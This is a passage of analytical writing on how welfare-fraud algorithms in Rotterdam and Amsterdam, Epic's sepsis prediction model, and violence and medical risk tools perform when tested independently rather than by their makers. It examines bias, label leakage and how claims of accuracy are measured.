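The Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), which audits the city government, examined the model in 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Nobody could trace how the builders had settled ethical questions, and residents could not find out how the model had contributed to their selection. The auditors also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city accepted all six recommendations.

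Rotterdam had one measure of the model's accuracy. According to the city's internal documents, the model was 50% better than random selection. When the city investigated people at random, about 21% had broken a rule. If the 50% refers to the share of checks that found a breach, 1,000 random checks would find about 210 breaches and 1,000 checks chosen by the model would find about 315. The other 685 people chosen by the model would go through a check that found nothing.

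The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the model's accuracy curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, since 105 extra breaches per 1,000 checks is a real difference, but it is a weak result for a model with 315 inputs. If the scores of people with and without breaches follow bell curves of equal width, a 50% gain in the top tenth corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.59, about what COMPAS achieved in the New Mexico jail. Random selection is also the easiest baseline to beat, and the city had no comparison with a short list of simple rules.

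### Learning from past investigations

The model was trained on data from 12,707 earlier investigations, according to a WIRED story republished by PS News (2023). The city had picked only some of these people at random. It chose others after anonymous tips or in themed studies, which might cover, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Later versions also included people whom the model itself had selected. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample.

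A made-up example shows how this can bias a score. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women have broken a rule. The city investigates men at random, so it finds breaches in 20% of their cases. It investigates women only after tips, and half the tips are right. The recorded breach rate is therefore 20% for men and 50% for women. A model fitted to these records will rate women as much riskier, although both groups break the rule at the same rate and no caseworker was prejudiced.

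*How to be fair?* (2024) calls this selection bias, meaning that the sample over- or under-represents some groups. It distinguishes this from label bias, in which the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what it is meant to predict. Records of past investigations can also have label bias, for instance if caseworkers judge the same mistake more severely in one group than in another. Collecting more records in the same way would not fix either problem.

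Rotterdam's training data was particularly short of young people. People under 27 made up about 7% of welfare recipients, so a representative sample would have contained about 880 of them, but the training data had 52. Yet age was the most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next one, and being young raised a person's score.

### What the model file revealed

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model, the code and the training data. Rotterdam refused to release the data and sent charts instead, but the charts' source code accidentally contained the underlying records, without names or investigation results.

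To see what drove the scores, the journalists made copies of the whole dataset and changed one characteristic at a time, such as making everyone a man in one copy and a woman in another. They counted how many people in each copy scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above it, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several characteristics together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

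Some inputs made little sense. Many people had the language code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and they were over-represented among the high scorers. Caseworkers wrote fewer comments about the attitude of people with weak Dutch, and having no comment slightly raised the score of the migrant worker profile that the journalists tested.

These tests show which facts raised a score, but not whether the higher scores were wrong. The journalists acknowledge that, without the investigation results, they could not check whether women or migrants had broken the rules less often than their scores implied. Higher breach rates might not have justified using language in the scores, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk based on their language.

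Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021, and told Lighthouse Reports that its own assessments had uncovered bias it could not remove. It is unclear how extensive those assessments were, because the city also confirmed that it had never used a script in its code for checking whether some groups were over-represented. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, says the 2023 investigation forced the suspension, but by then the model had been out of use for over a year. Work on a successor stopped in 2023.

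Another Dutch municipality, Nissewaard, stopped using a welfare algorithm from the company Totta Data Lab after TNO, a research institute, found a more basic fault. The algorithm produced different results from the same input, according to a government answer to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2021).

### Amsterdam's fifteen inputs

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

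Amsterdam's Smart Check assessed new welfare applications rather than existing recipients. Caseworkers had been screening each application and passing suspicious ones to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of them. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening so that investigators would check fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

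Amsterdam's design avoided several of Rotterdam's problems. It used 15 inputs, such as assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The method, an explainable boosting machine, lets people see how each input affects a score. The consulting firm Deloitte and two data protection bodies approved the design when the city consulted them, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop age and other inputs, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

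The labels still came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, which investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

### A correction that worked on old applications

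Amsterdam measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The first version did badly, wrongly flagging 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But its flags were more often right for non-Dutch applicants (67%) than for Dutch applicants (60%). The two measures conflicted because the groups had different base rates, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Amsterdam chose to equalise the burden of needless investigations between the groups.

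The data scientists weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and a bad application by reweighting the training cases. They gave more weight to Western nationals whose applications had deserved investigation and to non-Western nationals whose applications had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. They then retrained the model and tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, which staff had re-examined without any consequences for the applicants. The gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

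Amsterdam published these results as advantages of the new method. Its entry in the national algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still contains both claims, although it now lists the model as out of use.

### The pilot of 2023

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, its flags were hardly more likely to be right, and its bias changed direction.

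| Who or what did the selecting | More likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by 30%), non-Western nationals (almost double) |
| Reweighted model, on past applications | Western and non-Western nationals almost equal |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals |

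The pilot's errors were therefore in the same direction as the caseworkers'. It is hard to say which were worse because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. But the article reprinted by the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

Smart Check flagged too many applications because it had learned its probabilities from data in which more than half the cases were positive. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. If only 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and applications otherwise resembled the training cases, one with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of deserving it. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this by raising the threshold.

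The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause. The reweighting may have overcorrected. Its size depended on a pattern in past investigations, and if that pattern was weaker among the 2023 applicants, the same correction would have biased the model in the opposite direction. Chance may also have contributed. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants and half of the 1,600 were women, a 22% gap between the sexes would fall just short of statistical significance.

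Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting to correct for nationality widened the gap. A city spokesperson said its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

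### Honest testing or a bad idea from the start

Amsterdam arguably showed that a deployer can test its own system honestly. It measured its caseworkers' errors as well as the model's, which agencies rarely do, tried the model on a limited number of real cases, and acted on an embarrassing result. It also let journalists check the work. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists therefore had to rely partly on the city's word, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but they saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

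After the reweighting, the city's internal tests favoured the model on both accuracy and fairness, and Deloitte had approved the project. The live pilot contradicted both findings, so launching on that evidence, over the Participation Council's objections, would have been a mistake. Amsterdam had unusually strong reasons to stop. Another biased algorithm after the childcare scandal would have been politically damaging, and the city had no product to sell and had spent relatively little. A vendor with the same results would have had more to lose by publishing them.

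Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, drew the opposite lesson, that the city had applied every recommended safeguard to "fundamentally a bad idea". He thought a government should not judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour. Before the pilot, he had warned that correcting one bias could leave others in place, such as bias against migrant women. The Staatscommissie, a Dutch state commission on discrimination, has also questioned public bodies' use of profiling. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which one safeguard, a right of appeal, raised benefit recipients' trust in such systems only slightly.

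The pilot supports de Zwart's warning about side effects, but one model with a badly set threshold does not show that every such model would fail. The main objection would apply even to a more accurate model, because it concerns what governments may do to people who have given no cause for suspicion.

Bias remained after the pilot ended, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose selections its own analysis had found to be skewed against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

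## The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, but its early signs are easy to mistake for those of other illnesses, so a reliable warning a few hours before doctors would recognize it could save lives.

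Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score for sepsis, in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it when the best-known independent test of it appeared in 2021, whereas Amsterdam tried its welfare model on live cases before deciding whether to keep it.

### A new score every fifteen minutes

The model runs inside the hospital's record system. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it multiplies each item of the patient's latest information by a fixed weight and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. The weights come from a penalised logistic regression, which keeps them small to limit overfitting. Epic built the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

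Staff get an alert when a score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital used a threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

Much of the dispute over the model's accuracy comes from choices testers have to make. A patient who stays four days gets several hundred scores, and testers have to decide which ones count. They also have to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began, and experts still disagree about how to define sepsis.

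### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic told customers that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) traces this range to a document on a website open only to people at customer institutions. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. That may be true, but outsiders could not check the document, and Epic chose which tests it included. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher, said in Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* that without independent evaluation it is "hard to know how much to trust a model's confidential information sheet".

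Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published their test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the range Epic reported.

At the hospital's threshold of 6, the published figures give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
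|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 33% and the specificity 83%. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its PPV was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%, so clinicians would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one who had or would develop sepsis. Choosing patients at random would take about 15 assessments per case. (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15 as the figure for the model itself, which does not fit these counts.)

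The figure of eight assessments per case is also the most favourable count, because it assumes that staff assess each patient only once, at the first alert. If they reassessed a patient every time the score exceeded the threshold, they would need 109 assessments to find each case of sepsis that began within the next four hours.

The AUC measures how well a score ranks patients, but press reports often misread it as how often the score is right. Tech Brew's *Study*, for example, stated that the model was "only correct 63% of the time". By the counts above, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, less than the 93% it would have classified correctly by never raising an alert.

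### The 183 patients

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning hospitals need first. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", but that ordinary doctors and nurses would want a higher one.

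The objection about the threshold is partly valid for the number of false alarms but not for the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The hospital had also chosen a threshold within Epic's recommended range. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more sepsis cases, and it already missed two-thirds of them.

Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The number is the Michigan study's count of patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. The researchers presented it as a weakness because it was only 7% of all sepsis cases.

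The Epic Sepsis Model is better judged by the patients with sepsis whom doctors were slow to treat, since they most needed a warning. The model flagged about a fifth of them. It missed roughly 680, because about 60% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis it failed to flag got timely antibiotics anyway. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one whom doctors were slow to treat. A hospital might reasonably think that worthwhile, but these results make a much weaker case for the model than Epic's AUC suggested.

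The company also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The study compared periods before and after staff began receiving alerts, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the reduction. Kamran and colleagues cite other research in which the model did not lead to faster antibiotics.

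### Who had sepsis, and when

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Singh says that Epic "isn't wrong" by its own analysis and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

Epic had used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are an unreliable measure of sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the federal agencies that track sepsis. This difference in definitions probably explains part of the gap between their results. The Prisma study also relied on diagnosis codes, and its AUC was 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

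The other difference was timing. Epic had set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. According to Singh, the model learned to predict the cases doctors had spotted, at the moment they spotted them. But hospitals want help with cases their clinicians have not yet recognised.

The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score above 6 at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. A test that counts every score before 1:00 would credit the model with an early warning, although the doctor had acted first. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

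Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. They scored the model on three sets of predictions:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians also began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

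The model and the patients were the same throughout. Counting every score could produce an AUC above Epic's own range, but counting only the scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which can reveal poor blood flow to the tissues) would suggest that the model was no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so the last row describes the usual situation.

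Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. The researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, probably because sepsis is harder to detect that early and there is less data. The scoring method may also have lowered both models' AUCs, because it used each patient's highest score. Patients who never had one of these orders had their whole stay to reach a high score, while most patients with sepsis had only a few hours. That could explain why the Epic model's AUC fell below 0.5.

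Still, Epic's model lost more accuracy than the comparison model. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that some of the model's data reflected doctors' suspicions of sepsis, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Removing scores made after a blood culture order lowered accuracy more than doing the same for any other single kind of order. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

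Late alerts were also a problem in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Among patients who triggered an alert, 31% had sepsis at some point, compared with 12% in Michigan, but the median warning time was zero minutes. When the study counted only sepsis within six hours of the alert, the PPV was 7.6% and the sensitivity was 14.7%.

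### Nine hospitals, nine results

The model's accuracy also varied by hospital. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022 found that it did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common and patients had more other illnesses. One possible reason, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions.

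Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital from the study's researchers. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, both AUCs were 0.72. The pattern was not perfect, since one hospital with a rate of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70. None of the nine hospitals reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. The researchers thought the model might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

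### Northwell's review of Epic's tools

Patel and colleagues, who work at the New York health system Northwell, compared outside tests of Epic's predictive tools with the company's own figures. Their review covers 22 studies and more than 2.3 million patients. For five tools they could combine the results of at least two studies:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC in outside tests |
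|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's deterioration score performed almost exactly as well as the company had said. So did its tool for predicting deaths in intensive care, which had an AUC of 0.89 in its one outside test, compared with the 0.90 Epic reported. Not all of Epic's tools fell as far short of its claims as the sepsis model did, but the end-of-life and missed-appointment tools fell short by about as much.

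The review concludes that three tools, for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, fell short of Epic's range. The readmission shortfall is tiny, since the outside interval ends at 0.73, where Epic's begins. The pooled sepsis figure also rests on less independent evidence than its 11 entries suggest, because nine come from the nine-hospital study and the other two from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods. For the later Michigan study, the review used an AUC of 0.62, though the paper also reported 0.87 and 0.47. Of the three, 0.62 is the most comparable with the other studies, but the differences between them show how much a pooled average depends on which scores each study counted.

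In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that researchers had independently validated its current sepsis model. That was true, but by Epic's count more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, so its accuracy still mattered to patients.

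### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, as Rotterdam's welfare model did, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using scores the software produced during normal care. Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study. To compare the sites fairly, the team set each site's threshold at the level that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

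| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians acted | PPV | Flagged patients per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 4 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 5 |

This time Epic's claim about the AUC held up. Michigan's AUC was just below the company's range, and the other sites' were within or above it. Version 2 also outperformed version 1 on the same patients at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. For the patients it correctly flagged, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

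The jump from 0.63 in 2021 to between 0.82 and 0.92 overstates the improvement because the new study included people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Even version 1 had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on this broader population. The mix of patients also mattered in Dutta and colleagues' study of version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The AUC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

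The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues left them out on Epic's advice, because Version 2 is unreliable in that hour without that test. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there to about 42%.

The new definition of sepsis still depends partly on what clinicians do. A suspected infection counts under Sepsis-3 only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a case that every clinician missed would not appear in the data. Measured accuracy also depends on the definition. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. They had hidden the scores from clinicians, so alerts could not have influenced who received cultures and antibiotics. Accuracy under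 Sepsis-3 did not fall when they excluded scores from after cultures or antibiotics were ordered, but excluding scores from after the first lactate test reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of version 2's accuracy may therefore still come from following doctors' suspicions.

### Too many alerts

False alarms remain the main practical problem. Assessing four to eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis may be manageable if staff assess each patient only once. But Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours.

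*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reported even less encouraging results from three hospitals around Boston, where version 2 was running without local training. Judged by each patient's highest relevant score, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and produced six false alerts for every true one. When its predictions were judged hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

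The usual method, which uses the highest score, can overstate a model's accuracy because it ignores false alarms earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis, even though a nurse still has to respond to them. But 0.62 may be unusually low. Dutta and colleagues also judged individual predictions over eight hours, with a locally trained version, and got 0.84. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so their figure probably reflects little of the accuracy the model could gain from sepsis being most common soon after arrival.

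Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced their number. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence the alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. A hospital that silences alerts should test the model with the pause, since its accuracy without it may be misleading.

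None of these studies of version 2 tested whether patients do better because of it.

### A model that travelled well

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, did well at hospitals that had not helped to build it. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960 on 205,005 encounters from four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system.

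This was an external validation but not an independent evaluation. One co-author, Mark Sendak, had also worked on Sepsis Watch at Duke, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. His involvement does not make the result wrong, and developers may be the best people to install their model correctly at a new site. But they also choose how to define sepsis and which scores to count, and those choices changed the AUC of Epic's original model from 0.47 to 0.87.

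The contrast with Epic is also smaller than it first appears. Summa's results come only from emergency departments, where sepsis is easier to predict, and Tuttle and colleagues cite a study of 35,076 emergency visits in which Epic's version 2 had an AUC of 0.90. Sepsis Watch probably also produces many false alarms. Its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all possible thresholds, was between 0.18 and 0.25 at Summa. Epic's version 2 had 0.24 at Mass General Brigham under the Sepsis-3 definition, but the two are only loosely comparable because this measure depends on the base rate.

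## How much better tools look when their makers test them

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show better than the six cases how far makers' figures usually exceed independent ones. The most direct one found that tools for predicting violence looked considerably more accurate in studies that their designers had co-written, a pattern the paper calls the authorship effect.

### Nine tools for predicting violence

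Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) examined nine tools that clinicians commonly use to judge whether prisoners, psychiatric patients and others will offend. Some are actuarial, meaning the assessor adds up points for facts such as past offences and reads a probability off a table. Others list factors to consider but leave the final rating of low, moderate or high risk to the clinician's judgement.

The team needed four counts from each study: later offenders the tool flagged, later offenders it missed, non-offenders it flagged, and non-offenders it did not flag. Most papers did not print all four, so the team asked researchers for the missing figures. It collected 104 samples from 83 studies, covering 30,165 people, of whom 31% offended over an average of four and a half years. Tool designers co-wrote the studies behind 12 of the samples.

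The four counts combine into a single number, the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR):

DOR = (offenders flagged / offenders not flagged) ÷ (non-offenders flagged / non-offenders not flagged)

A diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of 1 means that the tool flags offenders and non-offenders equally often, and a higher DOR is better. The pooled DOR was 6.22 in studies by the tools' designers (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent studies (2.45 to 3.88).

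Doubling the DOR does not make a tool twice as accurate. If a tool's sensitivity and specificity both equal s, its DOR is (s/(1 − s))². A DOR of 6.22 then means that the tool classifies about 71% of people correctly, and 3.08 means about 64%. A coin toss would get 50%, so the tool's advantage over a coin toss is about a third smaller in independent tests. If the scores of offenders and non-offenders also follow bell curves of equal width, these DORs correspond to AUCs of about 0.79 and 0.69.

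Designers can earn money from their tools by selling manuals, running training courses and testifying as experts. None of the 25 studies with a designer or translator as an author included a conflict-of-interest statement saying so, although 6 of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures. Some authors may have made disclosures that the journals did not print.

### How firm is the authorship effect?

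Twelve samples is a small number, and the result depends on how the team counted. The main analysis treated both moderate and high ratings as flags. When the team counted only high ratings, it found no clear authorship effect (p = 0.31). Counting translators as designers also narrowed the difference, to a DOR of 4.45 against 3.04, which was no longer statistically significant.

The two sets of studies also differed in what they tested. Nine of the designers' 12 samples covered only violent offending, compared with 39 of the 92 independent ones. About a third of the independent samples tested two tools that do not appear in the designers' samples, and one of those, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, began as a measure of personality rather than risk. Independent evaluators may therefore have got worse results partly because they used tools for purposes the designers had not intended.

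Designers' studies also made more use of the tools that rely on clinical judgement, which did better than actuarial tools even in independent hands. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because it appears within both types:

| Type of tool | DOR in designers' studies | DOR in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | 5.38 | 2.56 |
| Clinical judgement | 8.60 | 5.07 |

Neither difference is statistically significant alone, which is unsurprising with six designers' samples in each row.

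The team then used meta-regression, a regression in which each data point is a whole sample, to see whether other features of the studies explained the gap. When they adjusted for the type of offending, the ethnic mix and the average age, the estimated effect of authorship grew slightly but became less certain, with its p-value rising from 0.02 to 0.08. The type of offending had almost no influence of its own.

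A more charitable explanation is that designers apply their tools more faithfully. They know the manual and may train assessors better. Similarly, officers stayed much longer in PredPol's boxes during the founders' field trial than in later routine use. In the meta-regressions, neither assessors' training nor agreement between assessors explained the results, and authorship remained significant after adjusting for either. However, training in the tool was reported for only 37 of the 104 samples, and a check on agreement between assessors for only 56. The team acknowledged that it had too little detail to test this explanation properly.

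If designers get better results because they use their tools as intended, that would not be bias, but their figures would still not be a good guide for buyers. A prison with ordinary staff and little time for training should expect results closer to those of independent studies.

Designers might also leave disappointing results unpublished. Singh, Grann and Fazel reported that the authorship effect was specific to journal articles, but they had only two designers' samples from outside journals. Those samples had an even higher DOR, 8.73, but the confidence interval ran from about 2 to 37, so they are very weak evidence for or against an effect outside journals.

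Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether tools performed better in their designers' studies. In 2008 Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini reviewed three actuarial tools and found that scores correlated with outcomes at 0.37 in designers' studies and 0.28 in others. They left out unpublished work and counted some people more than once. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had co-designed two of the three tools, fixed both problems in a 2010 reply and found similar AUCs whoever ran the study, though they gave no statistical test. A master's thesis by Guy, supervised by designers of other well-known tools, also found no effect of who ran the study. It relied on overlapping confidence intervals, which can occur even when there is a real difference.

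The reviewers with ties to the tools found no authorship effect, and those without ties found one. With so few reviews, this could easily be a coincidence, and Harris and colleagues' corrections were reasonable. An authorship effect in violence prediction is likely, but its size is much less certain than the two-to-one ratio suggests.

Later independent evidence fits the lower figure. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, pooled only independent tests on people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. For violent reoffending, the AUCs of the four tools with enough data ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The best result came from a ten-item section of a longer tool, which did about as well as the whole. Independence did not guarantee quality, since 49 of the 50 studies in the wider review had a high risk of bias, often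 because they never checked calibration. (Fazel co-wrote this review too and had helped to develop one of the 36 tools in it, which the paper discloses.)

### The usual fall in medicine

Medical researchers have published thousands of models that estimate a patient's risk of some outcome, so it is possible to compare a model's accuracy in the data used to build it with its accuracy in other data. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015) followed up 127 new models. Where other data were available, the median fall in AUC was 0.05. The AUC fell by at least 0.03 for 19 models and rose by that much for none.

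Overfitting would cause much of this fall even if developers had no stake in the results. Authorship made little difference, with a median fall of 0.04 when the new study shared authors with the original and 0.05 when it did not.

A much larger review found a somewhat bigger advantage for models tested by their makers. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, examined 1,382 models for heart disease, stroke and related conditions. The median AUC was 0.77 in development and 0.73 in external validation, and about one test in five matched or beat the original figure. They measured losses as a share of the AUC above 0.5, the part that reflects real predictive ability. On that scale, models lost 9.8 percentage points less when their makers reported the external test in the article that introduced the model than when unconnected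 authors tested it later. For a model that starts at 0.77, that is a difference of about 0.03 in AUC. When some of the original authors ran a test in a later article, the advantage was 7.3 points, but this could have been chance (p = 0.09).

The authorship gap in medicine is therefore much smaller than the roughly 0.10 gap for violence tools, possibly because a published formula gives the same answer whoever runs it, while violence tools depend on how assessors interpret a file or an interview. But the actuarial tools, which leave less to judgement, had just as large a gap in relative terms, so judgement can't fully explain the difference.

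A model's measured performance often depends more on which patients it is tested on than on who tests it. In Wessler and colleagues' review, models lost a median of 3.7% of their predictive ability on patients very similar to the original patients and 17.2% on patients who were only distantly similar. One model for predicting deaths after heart surgery had 94 external tests, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.90. With a range that wide, either a vendor or a critic could find a real result to support their case.

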